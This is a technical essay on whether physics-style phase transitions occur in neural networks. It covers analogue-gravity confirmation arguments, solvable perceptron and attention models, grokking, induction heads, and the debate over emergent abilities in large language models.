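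Because the factors are multiplied together, one small factor is enough to make the gain small. The table varies only the assumptions about $X$ and $M$. Its last column gives the limit as experiments succeed on more and more kinds of system.

| $P(X)$ | $P(M \mid X)$ | $P(M \mid \neg X)$ | Belief in $M$ before | After one experiment | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.600 | 0.648 | 0.8 |
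| 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.420 | 0.432 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.600 | 0.552 | 0.4 |

The gain is only about 0.01 for someone who doubts $X$, and zero for someone who thinks $X$ makes no difference to black holes. In the last row, the same observation counts against Hawking's model.

Dardashti and colleagues show that as more kinds of system are tested, the total gain in belief in $M$ approaches $P(\neg X)\,[P(M \mid X) - P(M \mid \neg X)]$. With the numbers in the first row, this limit is 0.2, which would raise belief from 0.6 to 0.8. If every further system had the same probabilities as the first, belief would reach 0.73 after three systems and 0.797 after ten. It can never pass 0.8, because that is the probability of $M$ for someone already certain of $X$. Experiments on fluids can at most settle $X$, which leaves the doubt about black holes themselves.

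### Is the argument circular?

Crowther and colleagues think that even this modest result assumes what it is supposed to show. Drawing a link from $X$ to $M$ assumes that black holes probably belong with the laboratory systems, which is what physicists want to find out. They find it absurd that enough laboratory work could make us ever more certain about black holes "without ever looking at a black hole". They give the analogy of a dualist about the mind, who doubts that the right functional organization is enough for consciousness. Observing thousands of conscious humans should not persuade the dualist that the population of China, taken as a whole, is conscious too.

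An example with two coins supports part of this objection. Let $A$ be the claim that the first coin landed heads, $M$ the claim that the second did, and $X$ the claim that both did. If $X$ is true, $A$ and $M$ are certain; if it is false, each has a probability of one third. If the experiment is looking at the first coin, all the inequalities in the theorem hold. Someone who sees heads should raise their belief in $X$ from one quarter to one half. The method above would then raise their belief in $M$ from one half to two thirds, but it should stay at one half because the coins are independent. The method fails because, if $X$ is false, heads on the first coin guarantees tails on the second, and the network has no link between $A$ and $M$ to represent this.

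Experiments on fluids could make the general claim about short wavelengths more probable by removing one way it could be false, without making anything about black holes more probable. To exclude this possibility, someone has to show that fluids and black holes would be unaffected for the same reason. Renormalization provides such a reason for magnets and fluids near a critical point.

Crowther and colleagues go further and deny that dumb holes can confirm anything about black holes. Nappo and Cangiotti (2025), in *What's so special about black hole simulations?*, reply that the same reasoning would rule out good inferences elsewhere in science. Galileo had no independent proof that light travels in straight lines on the moon, but the wavy lines he saw there were still good evidence for lunar mountains because they resembled the shadows that mountains cast on Earth. Astronomers also routinely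 use nearby stars to predict the properties of stars they cannot examine closely.

Nappo and Cangiotti treat the dumb hole as an ordinary material analogy in Hesse's sense, like a drug trial on mice. Dumb holes and black holes both have a stable horizon, waves with a maximum speed, and unknown or different physics at the smallest scales. Physicists can recognize these similarities without assuming that Hawking's model is right. Nappo and Cangiotti think that seeing radiation from a dumb hole gives limited but real support to Hawking's prediction, and that only something like direct observation of black holes could give strong support.

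This is a reasonable middle position, but its weakest point is the requirement that no critical difference be known. Nappo and Cangiotti cite Unruh's remark that it is "hard to imagine" what could make black holes behave differently. Physicists know very little about gravity at the shortest distances, so it is not surprising that they struggle to imagine what might go wrong there. By contrast, we have a positive reason to expect mice to resemble humans, since the two share ancestors.

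The two sides also give experimenters different advice. Dardashti and colleagues prove that, other things being equal, an experiment confirms more if physicists were less sure beforehand that the model fits the laboratory system. Physicists would therefore learn more from superfluid helium-3 than from Bose–Einstein condensates, which they understand better. In an earlier paper, *What is so special about analogue simulations?* (2022), Nappo and Cangiotti object that experimenters who don't understand their material cannot tell whether they have produced an analogue of Hawking radiation. This objection doesn't refute the theorem, which holds the experiment's reliability fixed. But in practice a poorly understood material would probably make the experiment less reliable, which could cancel the advantage.

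### Where the numbers come from

The table shows how much depends on beliefs that nobody has measured. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Linnemann and Wüthrich, June 2026) argues that physicists would not call such a result confirmation. It discusses research on gravitational waves, the ripples in space that merging black holes send out. For early detections, researchers had little evidence for choosing priors for the masses and spins of the merging objects. Once they had a catalog of mergers, they could base the priors on it, and some conclusions changed. For one event, a mass estimate fell from 45 to 38 times the mass of the sun, and a spin that had seemed to differ from zero no longer did. When a result depends this much on the prior, researchers treat that as a reason to collect more data.

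No experiment on a fluid can measure how much $X$ matters for black holes. Linnemann and Wüthrich argue that physicists would need a well-tested theory of gravity at the shortest distances to be confident about that. Until they have one, the priors are too insecure for a dumb hole to confirm anything about black holes. But if they had one, they could use it to work out whether black holes radiate, and the dumb hole would add nothing.

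This dilemma leaves out cases of partial knowledge. Evans, Hangleiter and Thébault (2021), in *How to engineer a quantum wavefunction*, discuss atoms that physicists hold in a lattice of laser light. The same mathematical model describes these atoms and certain arrays of superconducting islands. In both systems, particles flow freely if hopping between sites dominates and stay put if repulsion between particles dominates. Physicists have observed this change in the superconducting arrays, which is direct evidence that the model applies to the arrays under some conditions. They can then use the atoms, which are much easier to control, to study conditions that are hard to reach in a superconductor. Evans and colleagues claim that the atoms give only moderate support for conclusions about the superconductor, but more than a dumb hole can give for conclusions about a black hole.

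In *Putting theory in its place*, Field (2021) states more generally that we can expect a relevant universality argument for a system when physicists either know enough about the structure of its small-scale physics or can test its large-scale behavior. Magnets and fluids meet both conditions, but black holes currently meet neither for Hawking radiation.

### Present and future AI systems

Field and the other participants in this debate write about physics, so applying her conditions to AI is an extrapolation. People with full access to an existing neural network can inspect both levels. They can read every weight, and they can measure how the network's loss or test scores change as they vary its data or size. Reading the weights does not by itself explain how they work together, so the large-scale measurements will often be more useful. Someone who suspects that a network has the same kind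 of transition as a magnet can look for it in the network.

A future AI system does not yet have weights to read or behavior to test. An experiment on a magnet might raise our confidence in a general claim $X$ about large systems with many interacting parts. But experiments on magnets cannot show how much $X$ matters for a claim $M$ about the future system, which is measured by the difference between $P(M \mid X)$ and $P(M \mid \neg X)$.

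Today's networks are better evidence about future AI than magnets are, because future systems may share their design and training methods. Researchers can also check whether a result from small networks holds in the largest ones they have, much as physicists can check the model of the laser-trapped atoms against real superconductors. For networks larger than any they have tested, researchers have to assume that nothing important changes with size, and anyone who predicts a phase transition in future AI rejects that assumption.

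## In which neural networks has a phase transition been shown?

Physicists have looked for phase transitions in neural networks since the 1980s. In several simple networks, they have derived one from the same kind of sum that describes a magnet, so these results don't depend on an analogy. But each derivation relies on simplifications, most of which don't hold for large AI models.

One of the earliest cases is a model of memory that John Hopfield described in 1982. Each neuron is either +1 or −1 and is connected to every other neuron. To store a set of patterns, the designer sets the connection between two neurons according to how often they agree across the patterns. Each neuron then repeatedly takes the sign of the weighted sum of the others, with some random noise. Hopfield noticed that physicists already used this procedure to simulate magnets. Kinzel (1997), in *Phase Transitions of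 Neural Networks*, gives the example of 400 neurons that store a picture of the letter A and 31 random patterns. Starting from a noisy A, the network recovers the original more or less completely in a few steps.

In 1987 Daniel Amit and colleagues solved the model for infinitely many neurons. The order parameter is the overlap between the network's state and a stored pattern. It obeys the magnet's mean field equation with an extra noise term from the other patterns. The control parameter is the number of patterns per neuron. Up to about 0.14, the network recalls its patterns well (the network with the letter A is at 0.08). Beyond that, the overlap drops discontinuously to zero.

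### Loss as energy

Hopfield's network recalls patterns with fixed weights, but learning changes the weights. To describe learning, physicists therefore let the weights $W$ take the place of the spins. Suppose that a program keeps proposing small random changes to the weights. It accepts every change that lowers the training error $E(W)$, and it accepts a change that raises the error by $\Delta$ with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$. After a long time, the probability of finding the network with weights $W$ settles at

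$$P(W) = \frac{e^{-E(W)/T}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_W e^{-E(W)/T}$$

This is the magnet's sum again, with error in place of energy and with the noise in training as the temperature $T$.

Bayes' theorem leads to the same form without any noise. Because the loss $L(W)$ is an average negative log probability, the network assigns the $n$ training examples a joint probability of $e^{-nL(W)}$. A prior $\varphi(W)$ over the weights therefore gives a posterior proportional to $\varphi(W)\,e^{-nL(W)}$. The number of examples takes the place of $1/T$, so adding data resembles cooling.

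On either reading, low loss competes with entropy, which is the logarithm of the number of weight settings in a group. A lower loss makes any single setting more probable, but a group with a mediocre loss may be more probable overall because it contains vastly more settings. A transition can occur if more data shifts most of the probability from one group to another far from it.

### A student and a teacher

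The perceptron, about the simplest network that learns, multiplies each of its $N$ inputs by a weight and outputs the sign of the sum. Suppose every weight is +1 or −1, like a spin. One perceptron, the teacher, labels random inputs, and another, the student, has to find weights that reproduce the labels. The control parameter is $\alpha$, the number of examples per weight. The order parameter is the overlap $R$, the product of the student's weight and the teacher's, averaged over all $N$ positions. It is 1 for a student identical to the teacher and about 0 for a random one.

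Haussler, Kearns and colleagues, in *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*, get a long way by counting the students that make no mistakes on the training examples. The angle between the student's weights and the teacher's is $\arccos R$. They disagree about a random input with probability $\arccos(R)/\pi$, which is one half at $R = 0$ and zero at $R = 1$. A student with overlap $R$ therefore agrees with the teacher on all $\alpha N$ examples with probability

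$$\left(1 - \frac{\arccos R}{\pi}\right)^{\alpha N}$$

Such a student differs from the teacher in $N(1-R)/2$ of its weights. For large $N$, the number of ways to choose those weights is about $e^{N s(R)}$, where $s$ is the entropy per weight:

$$s(R) = -\frac{1+R}{2}\ln\frac{1+R}{2} - \frac{1-R}{2}\ln\frac{1-R}{2}$$

Multiplying the two gives the average number of error-free students with overlap $R$. It is about $e^{N g(R)}$, with

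$$g(R) = s(R) + \alpha \ln\left(1 - \frac{\arccos R}{\pi}\right)$$

The table gives some values of $g$.

| $\alpha$ | $R = 0$ | $R = 0.5$ | $R = 0.7$ | $R = 0.9$ | $R = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.000 | 0.157 | 0.131 | 0.044 | 0 |
| 1.3 | −0.208 | 0.035 | 0.043 | −0.003 | 0 |
| 1.45 | −0.312 | −0.026 | −0.001 | −0.026 | 0 |
| 1.6 | −0.416 | −0.086 | −0.044 | −0.049 | 0 |

A positive value means that exponentially many such students exist, and a negative one means that practically none do. At $R = 1$ there is exactly one, so the value stays at zero. The most numerous error-free students have an overlap of about 0.50 at $\alpha = 1$, 0.63 at $\alpha = 1.3$ and 0.70 at $\alpha \approx 1.448$, where they still get a quarter of new inputs wrong. At $\alpha \approx 1.448$ the last positive value disappears and only the perfect student is left, so $R$ jumps from 0.70 to 1.

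The jump gets sharper as the network grows because $N$ multiplies $g$. With ten weights, the formula gives an average of about 1.5 error-free students near $R = 0.7$ at $\alpha = 1.3$, and 0.6 at $\alpha = 1.6$. With a thousand weights, the same increase in $\alpha$ takes the average from roughly $10^{18}$ to roughly $10^{-19}$.

Physicists call this calculation annealed. It averages the number of surviving students over all possible sets of examples, and a few unusual sets with huge numbers of survivors can dominate the average. It therefore gives a rigorous upper limit on the threshold rather than its exact value. Lyuu and Rivin (1992), in *Tight Bounds on Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons*, put the limit at 1.44797 and report numerical calculations for up to 1,000,002 weights.

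With a typical set of examples, the jump comes earlier. In 1990 Géza Györgyi calculated the typical case with the replica method, a technique from the physics of disordered magnets that nobody had yet proved valid for this problem. Haussler and colleagues give the resulting threshold as 1.245 and report that exhaustive computer searches with up to 32 weights are consistent with it. In *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2017), Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues proved the replica formula correct and put the threshold at about 1.249. Papers such as *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) still use the older figure, but the difference is too small to matter here.

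### Which networks jump

The perceptron's jump depends on its weights being binary. Barbier and colleagues also found that the error falls smoothly with more data in a perceptron whose weights are either zero or drawn from a bell curve. A student with continuous weights can always move slightly closer to the teacher, whereas a student with binary weights that doesn't match the teacher exactly must differ from it by at least one whole weight. Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992) found this contrast more generally in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*. When the weights vary continuously and the outputs are smooth, the error eventually falls as an inverse power of the number of examples. Networks that are not smooth can jump discontinuously to perfect generalization if they can exactly reproduce the rule they are learning.

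Networks with continuous weights can still have a discontinuous transition. In a committee machine, several perceptrons vote on the answer. Schwarze and Hertz (1993), in *Discontinuous Generalization in Large Committee Machines*, calculated that with many perceptrons, the error drops discontinuously for both kinds of weights once the number of training examples is comparable to the number of weights. In a parity machine, the output is the product of the perceptrons' signs. According to *Phase transitions in the generalization behaviour of multilayer perceptrons*, a parity machine starts to generalize through a continuous transition if it has two perceptrons and a discontinuous one if it has three or more.

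Even where theory predicts a jump, an algorithm may need more data to make it. Above 1.249 examples per weight, the data are enough to identify the binary teacher, but the efficient algorithm that Barbier and colleagues studied succeeds only above 1.493. Between those values, a search through all $2^N$ students would work, but in 2017 they knew of no efficient method that would. The gap is wider for a committee of two binary perceptrons, for which *Mean-field methods and algorithmic perspectives for high-dimensional machine learning* (2021) reports a threshold of 1.54 for perfect generalization and 1.99 for the same type of algorithm.

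First-order transitions can be delayed in this way, as when very pure water stays liquid below its freezing point. Kinzel describes a binary perceptron that learns with a great deal of noise, where the control parameter is $\alpha/T$. The perfect state becomes favored at 1.69, but the imperfect state remains locally stable up to 2.08, so the perceptron can stay stuck in it. Raising and then lowering the amount of data would also produce hysteresis, in which the perceptron jumps between states at different points on the way up and on the way down.

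### Attention to position or to meaning

Modern language models are transformers, networks built around attention, which combines information from different words in a text. *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model* (Cui, Behrens and colleagues, 2024) derives a transition for a single layer of attention. Such a layer can combine words based on their positions in the sentence or on their meanings. In the paper's main example, a student layer is trained to imitate a teacher that uses a mixture of 30 percent position and 70 percent meaning.

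The control parameter is again $\alpha$, here the number of training sentences divided by $d$, the number of values that represent each word. The two order parameters measure how much the student's weights overlap with the teacher's semantic weights ($\theta$) and with the signal that marks position ($m$). Cui and colleagues find two competing solutions. With little data, the solution with the lowest training loss relies on position, with $m > 0$ and $\theta = 0$. Above a critical $\alpha$, a semantic solution with $\theta > 0$ and $m = 0$ has the lowest loss. The best solution switches even though both solutions change gradually, much as two phases exchange stability in a first-order transition.

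The theory applies when $d$ and the number of sentences are both infinite. To test it on finite networks, Cui and colleagues trained models with $d = 1{,}000$, averaging each measurement over 24 instances, and the overlaps agreed well with the predictions. They also ran 30 experiments at each of ten sizes from $d = 10$ to $d = 500$, with $\alpha$ fixed at 1.5, and found that the overlaps clustered more tightly as the models grew, as they should in a real phase transition. The semantic solution also makes a practical difference. With enough data, the attention layer beats a simple model that uses only position, and in every setting they tried, it began to do so at or above the critical $\alpha$.

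But this transition is a change in which solution is best, and training may not find the best solution. To reach the semantic one, Cui and colleagues started gradient descent at the teacher's own weights, which are what the student is supposed to learn. From random starting points, training reached either solution or got stuck elsewhere. The derivation also assumes without proof that a certain algorithm converges. The model is very simple, with one layer and "sentences" of two independent random words.

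### From pentagon to hexagon

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) studies an even smaller network. It receives six numbers, only one of which is nonzero at a time, compresses them into two, and tries to reconstruct the original six. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. Each input corresponds to an arrow in the plane, and in many solutions the tips of the arrows form a regular polygon, such as a hexagon that includes all six inputs or a pentagon that leaves one out.

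Their mathematics comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many different settings of the weights do the same thing. It assigns each group of solutions a free energy,

$$F \approx nL + \lambda \ln n$$

plus a term that stays roughly constant. The group with the lowest $F$ holds most of the probability in the Bayesian distribution over weights. The number $\lambda$, the local learning coefficient, measures complexity. For the pentagon and hexagon it equals half the number of independent directions in which a small change of the weights raises the loss. The pentagon has a loss of 0.06874 and $\lambda = 7$, and the hexagon has a loss of 0.04819 and $\lambda = 8.5$. Since $n$ grows much faster than $\ln n$, the simpler pentagon wins when there are few examples and the more accurate hexagon wins when there are many.

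The theory predicts the switch at about $n = 600$. Chen and colleagues drew samples from the Bayesian distribution for ten datasets at each value of $n$ and saw the switch between 600 and 700, which is an impressive match. But "phase transition" has a looser meaning here than it does for a magnet, because the network stays fixed at 18 adjustable numbers and only the amount of data goes to infinity.

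In 400 runs of ordinary training by gradient descent, Chen and colleagues found that the loss fell in steps, with plateaus at the solutions they had identified mathematically. Each drop in loss came with a rise in estimated complexity. But they never saw a run go from the pentagon to the hexagon, a transition they had confirmed in the Bayesian distribution. They suggest that this transition may be possible in training but very unlikely at any given step. They conjecture that every jump in training has an underlying Bayesian transition, but note that a Bayesian transition need not produce a jump in training. They could not determine whether the conjecture held for two of the jumps they observed.

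### Grokking

Grokking, a form of delayed learning and one of Steinhardt's four AI cases, is the best-known abrupt change within a single training run. Alethea Power and colleagues introduced it in a 2022 paper on networks that learn modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock.

The network changes more gradually inside than the late rise in its accuracy on new problems suggests. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer adds numbers modulo 113. It represents the numbers as rotations around a circle and combines the rotations. Knowing the mechanism let them measure how much of it existed at each stage of training. It grew steadily while accuracy on new problems was still poor, and accuracy shot up later, as training removed what was left of the memorized answers.

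The essay *Emergent abilities and grokking* describes a similar result for networks that learn whether a hidden subset of the input bits contains an odd number of ones. The loss drops abruptly, but the weights on the relevant bits grow gradually. The essay compares this to an athlete whose jumps get gradually higher while their chance of clearing a one-meter hurdle rises sharply. Findings like these do not rule out a phase transition, but they mean that accuracy on new problems is a poor order parameter. A better one would measure the mechanism directly.

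Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023) study two models in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*. In one, a student network learns a function computed by a teacher, with a large linear part and a smaller cubic part. The order parameter is the overlap of a single hidden neuron's weights in the student with the teacher's weights. They train the student by gradient descent with added noise until its statistics stop changing. The control parameter can be the noise, the number of examples or the width of the network.

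With a lot of noise or little data, every neuron's overlap fluctuates around zero. Past the transition, some neurons settle near the teacher's weights while the others' overlaps still fluctuate around zero. Rubin and colleagues compare the first group to droplets in a vapor, since both phases coexist, as in boiling. With still more data, all the neurons end up near the teacher's weights. To test the theory, they trained 200 networks at each of several sizes, starting with 700 hidden neurons, 150 inputs and 3,000 examples. As they scaled up all three numbers together, a sharp transition developed at a noise level of about 0.18, where the network began to learn the cubic part.

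This is strong evidence for a first-order transition in what the network learns. It is weaker evidence about grokking, because the most striking thing about grokking is the long delay, and an equilibrium analysis doesn't describe how long learning takes. The approximation that Rubin and colleagues use also "washes out" the difference between performance on training examples and on new ones, though they report that the changes in the neurons occur with finite datasets too. In their other model, which adds numbers modulo 401, they calculate that the network's error falls by about 30 percent across the mixed phase, a much smaller change than going from chance to perfect performance.

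Theories also differ on the type of transition. *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent* (Žunkovič and Ilievski, 2022) treats grokking as a second-order, or continuous, transition in a different solvable model. Both analyses may be right about their own networks, because "grokking" describes the shape of a learning curve, and more than one mechanism could produce that shape.

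### Language models during training

The most prominent example in real language models is the formation of induction heads. An induction head is a part of a transformer that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts that whatever followed it then will follow again. If a text mentions Ada Lovelace and "Ada" later appears again, the induction head makes "Lovelace" more probable. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) studied 34 transformers during training. In models with at least two layers, induction heads formed within a short period early in training. In the same period, the loss curve showed a bump, and the models became much better at using earlier parts of a text to predict later ones. Transformers with a single layer showed no such change.

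Olsson and colleagues called this a phase change. The control parameter is training time, and a natural order parameter is how much lower the loss is late in a passage than near its beginning. The change is abrupt, and several measures show it at the same point in training. But Olsson and colleagues did not derive it from a competition between solutions, as Cui and colleagues did for their layer of attention, or show that it becomes sharper in larger models. Chen and colleagues mention it among the transitions in deep learning whose formal status "has remained elusive".

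In November 2025, Hong and Hong made a more explicit claim in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*. They trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters to predict Shakespeare's text one character at a time, using five random seeds. The training and validation losses fell smoothly, but between passes 230 and 250 through the training data, several statistics of the generated text changed together. The average length of correctly spelled words rose from about 1.5 letters to 2.5, and the variety of misspelled words peaked and then fell sharply.

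Hong and Hong's main order parameter is the variance of word counts divided by the mean. They cut generated text into 21-word windows and count the correct and incorrect words in each. As training proceeds, the ratio for correct words falls from about 1 to below 1, while the ratio for incorrect words rises from below 1 to about 1. They consider this flip a sign of reorganization, but smooth improvement would produce it too. If each word is independently correct with probability $p$, the number of correct words in a window has mean $21p$ and variance $21p(1-p)$. The ratio is then $1-p$ for correct words and $p$ for incorrect ones, so as $p$ rises from near 0 to near 1, the first ratio falls from near 1 to near 0 and the second rises from near 0 to near 1, however gradual the change in $p$.

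The longer words are better evidence that something changed quickly. But Hong and Hong trained models of only one size and left for future work whether the change sharpens with size, so the evidence for a phase transition is so far only a steep curve.

### Why the derivations don't carry over

The solvable models assume that inputs are independent draws from a simple distribution and that a teacher supplies the answers, usually one that the student could match exactly. Human language has structure at every level, from spelling to plot, and no transformer generated it. This difference could matter a great deal, because the jump to perfect generalization that Seung and colleagues describe requires a rule that the network can reproduce exactly. For rules that the network cannot reproduce, they found that their simpler approximations generally give the wrong learning curves.

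Most of the derivations also describe either equilibrium or the best available solution. Developers of large language models usually stop training while the loss is still falling, long before the weights could reach equilibrium, so the predicted transitions may not occur in these models. Even in a network with 18 parameters, gradient descent failed to make the predicted transition to a hexagon.

The limit of infinite size is harder to define for a real model than for a perceptron, in which the numbers of weights and examples grow together at a fixed ratio. For a language model, it is unclear which of width, depth, vocabulary, context length and amount of data should grow, and at what rates. That choice can determine whether there is a transition at all. In the most common theory of infinitely wide networks, the neurons do not adapt to the task. Rubin and colleagues estimate that such a network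 would need about 500,000 examples to learn the cubic part of their teacher's function, while their finite networks began to learn it with 3,000. Cui and colleagues built their simplified attention layer because, they say, the models studied in interpretability research, which examines how trained networks work internally, lack a workable definition of the limit.

Researchers could still look for a transition in real transformers without deriving it first. They would have to train a series of increasingly large models, choose in advance how the amount of data should grow with model size, and check whether a specific mechanism, such as an induction head, appears over a narrower range of the control parameter in each larger model.

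## Are sudden jumps in language models' abilities phase transitions?

OpenAI's GPT-3 models became steadily better at predicting text as they grew, but their ability to add three-digit numbers seemed to appear suddenly. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) reports that models with fewer than 6 billion parameters answered correctly less than 1 percent of the time. A model with 13 billion parameters reached 8 percent, and the largest, with 175 billion, reached 80 percent.

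Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected many such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it couldn't have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. For example, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of word meanings. GPT-3's developers suspected the model's design and suggested trying a different one. But PaLM, a later Google model with 540 billion parameters and broadly the same design, did clearly better than chance.

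Wei and colleagues also call such a change a phase transition, meaning a dramatic change in behavior that nobody would have foreseen from smaller systems. Because this definition is about surprise, a model's abilities could meet it without the model having anything like the phases of water.

### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps came mostly from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens (words or pieces of words) and the model gets each one right with probability $p$, independently of the others. It then gets the whole answer right with probability $p^{10}$.

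| Chance that a token is right | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.8 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily down the table, but the number of perfect answers stays near zero at first and then rises steeply.

To connect this with size, Schaeffer and colleagues assume that the loss per token falls as a power of the number of parameters $N$. For an answer of $L$ tokens, this gives

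$$\text{accuracy}(N) = e^{-L\,(c/N)^{a}}$$

where $c$ and $a$ are constants. Two of the GPT-3 figures are enough to fix this curve for three-digit addition. The negative logarithm of the accuracy is 2.53 at 13 billion parameters and 0.22 at 175 billion, so $a$ is about 0.93. The formula then implies an accuracy of about 0.6 percent at 6 billion parameters, which fits the reported figure of less than 1 percent for smaller models. Nothing abrupt has to happen inside the models to produce these scores.

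But a smooth change can still be fast. With $a = 0.93$, doubling the number of parameters nearly halves the loss on addition, whereas it lowers a language model's overall loss by only a few percent. The formula explains the shape of the curve but not why addition improves so much faster than most other things.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on the GPT-3 family's arithmetic. When they scored the same answers by how many tokens someone would have to change to correct them, the improvement with size became smooth. When they used more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 benchmarks, they found that more than 92 percent of the claimed jumps occurred under two measures. One gives credit only for an exactly correct answer, and the other gives credit on a multiple-choice question only if the model assigns the highest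 probability to the right option. This percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-Bench tasks use those measures. They also produced apparent jumps deliberately. A family of networks that got gradually better at reading handwritten digits appeared to improve suddenly when the score required them to read several digits correctly in a row.

The explanation works better for addition than for multiple choice. A multiple-choice answer can be a single token, so there are no errors to compound. The score on one question flips from 0 to 1 when the right option becomes the most probable, but a benchmark score is an average over many questions. If these flipped at very different model sizes, the average would rise smoothly. A jump in the average means that many questions flipped at similar sizes, which the scoring rule doesn't explain. Wei and colleagues had already conceded that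 exact matching can disguise gradual improvement, but they pointed out that jumps also occur on classification tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues say they are not claiming that language models can't have emergent abilities.

All-or-nothing scores are also sometimes appropriate. The essay *Emergent abilities and grokking* points out that one wrong step in a long chain of reasoning can ruin the result. Users may therefore see a real jump in what a model is good for, even if each step became more reliable only gradually. This jump matters to anyone planning to use the model, but it isn't evidence that the network has changed phase.

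### Jumps that survive a smoother measure

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. One reason is an experiment by Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024). In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, they plotted abilities against loss instead of model size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, saved copies during training and tested them on 12 benchmarks. On eight of these, scores rose steadily from the start. On the other four, two collections of exam questions and two of math word problems, all three models did no better than random guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then their scores climbed gradually. Models with the same loss got similar scores whatever their size.

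Du and colleagues repeated the analysis for the exam questions with two smooth measures, and the threshold remained. The measures were the probability that the model gave to the right option and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities for all the options. Schaeffer and colleagues had used the Brier score to make jumps disappear in LaMDA, a family of Google models.

The Brier score can mislead because it can improve while a model still knows none of the answers. A model that knows nothing and puts all its confidence in one of four options has an average score of 1.5. If it learns only to spread its confidence evenly, the score improves to 0.75. Du and colleagues found that their models' Brier scores improved before the threshold but stayed no better than 0.75. A smooth curve can therefore hide the point at which a model starts to know anything. *Why are LLMs'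 abilities emergent?* (2025) concludes more generally that the dispute partly concerns what a measure shows about mastery of the task, and not only the measure's mathematical form.

The curve still bends here, but it doesn't jump. The bend somewhat resembles how magnetization starts to grow at a magnet's critical temperature. But an experimenter sets a magnet's temperature directly, while a network's loss results from training. The figure of 2.2 also has no general meaning, because loss depends on the training text and how a program divides it into tokens. On the exam questions, part of the bend may come from models learning to answer in the required format, which researchers have found to cause such jumps. That would not explain the bend on the math problems, where the models write out their answers.

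### One size, different results

Most scaling curves show a single training run for each model size, but *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports hundreds. In one experiment, the researchers trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 random seeds for each size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the scores formed two clusters, one high and one low, with few networks in between.

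As the networks grew, the share that scored above 20 percent mostly rose gradually, but the most common score jumped once the high cluster became the larger one. Suppose the chance of success at five successive sizes is 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent. A researcher who trains one network at each size might see two failures followed by three successes, and conclude that the ability appears at the third size. If she trained networks with many different seeds at each size and averaged the results, she would see a steady rise.

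Zhao and colleagues still found two clusters when they replaced accuracy with a smooth measure, the highest loss on any token in the answer, so the clusters are not just a product of scoring. One abrupt change did not depend on the seed. Networks with fewer than three layers never managed the longer additions, but some with three layers did. This minimum was well below the size at which most seeds succeeded.

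Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues ran a more realistic test on a small one, Qwen2.5, with half a billion parameters. They reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values 80 times, and trained each version on a mixture of news and multiple-choice exam questions. When exam questions made up 5 percent of the mixture, most versions scored near zero because they could not produce a valid answer. At 10 percent, one cluster stayed near zero and another scored 25 percent or more. Above 20 percent, all 80 versions scored around 25 percent or better. Since random guessing gives 25 percent, the upper cluster had mainly learned to produce a valid answer. This is a fairly basic ability, and resetting two parts of a trained model is not the same as training it from scratch.

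Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, avoided the second problem by using Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers trained some of the smaller sizes with several seeds and saved copies during training. They tested five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each, on simple tasks such as repeating a sequence of numbers or continuing a numbered list. At 160 and 410 million parameters, all ten models learned to repeat the sequence, while some of the smaller models never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but when they learned it varied randomly from seed to seed. Within a single run, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next.

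A transformer contains many attention heads, each of which determines which earlier tokens the model draws on at each point. Baherwani and colleagues recorded the attention patterns of up to 16 heads just after the jump and imposed them on the copy saved just before it. This recovered most of the new ability without further training, which suggests that the main change was in the attention patterns and that the earlier copy already had nearly everything else it needed.

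An artificial task makes it easier to see why finding the right pattern takes so long. Baherwani and colleagues trained a small transformer to compute 16 new bits from 16 input bits, with each new bit depending on three of the inputs. Its loss stayed flat for long stretches and dropped whenever it found the relevant bits for another output. When they biased its attention toward the right bits, it learned the task smoothly and almost at once. In a second task, longer inputs made the search harder, and when the input was a state of 512 cells, the network made no progress in 10,000 training steps.

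These results fit the idea that many small, abrupt gains can add up to a smooth overall loss curve. Even within the repetition task, a model learned to solve different examples at different times. But the Pythia models are small and the tasks are simple, and Baherwani and colleagues say it is an open question whether larger models acquire more sophisticated abilities in the same way.

### Two phases or a search?

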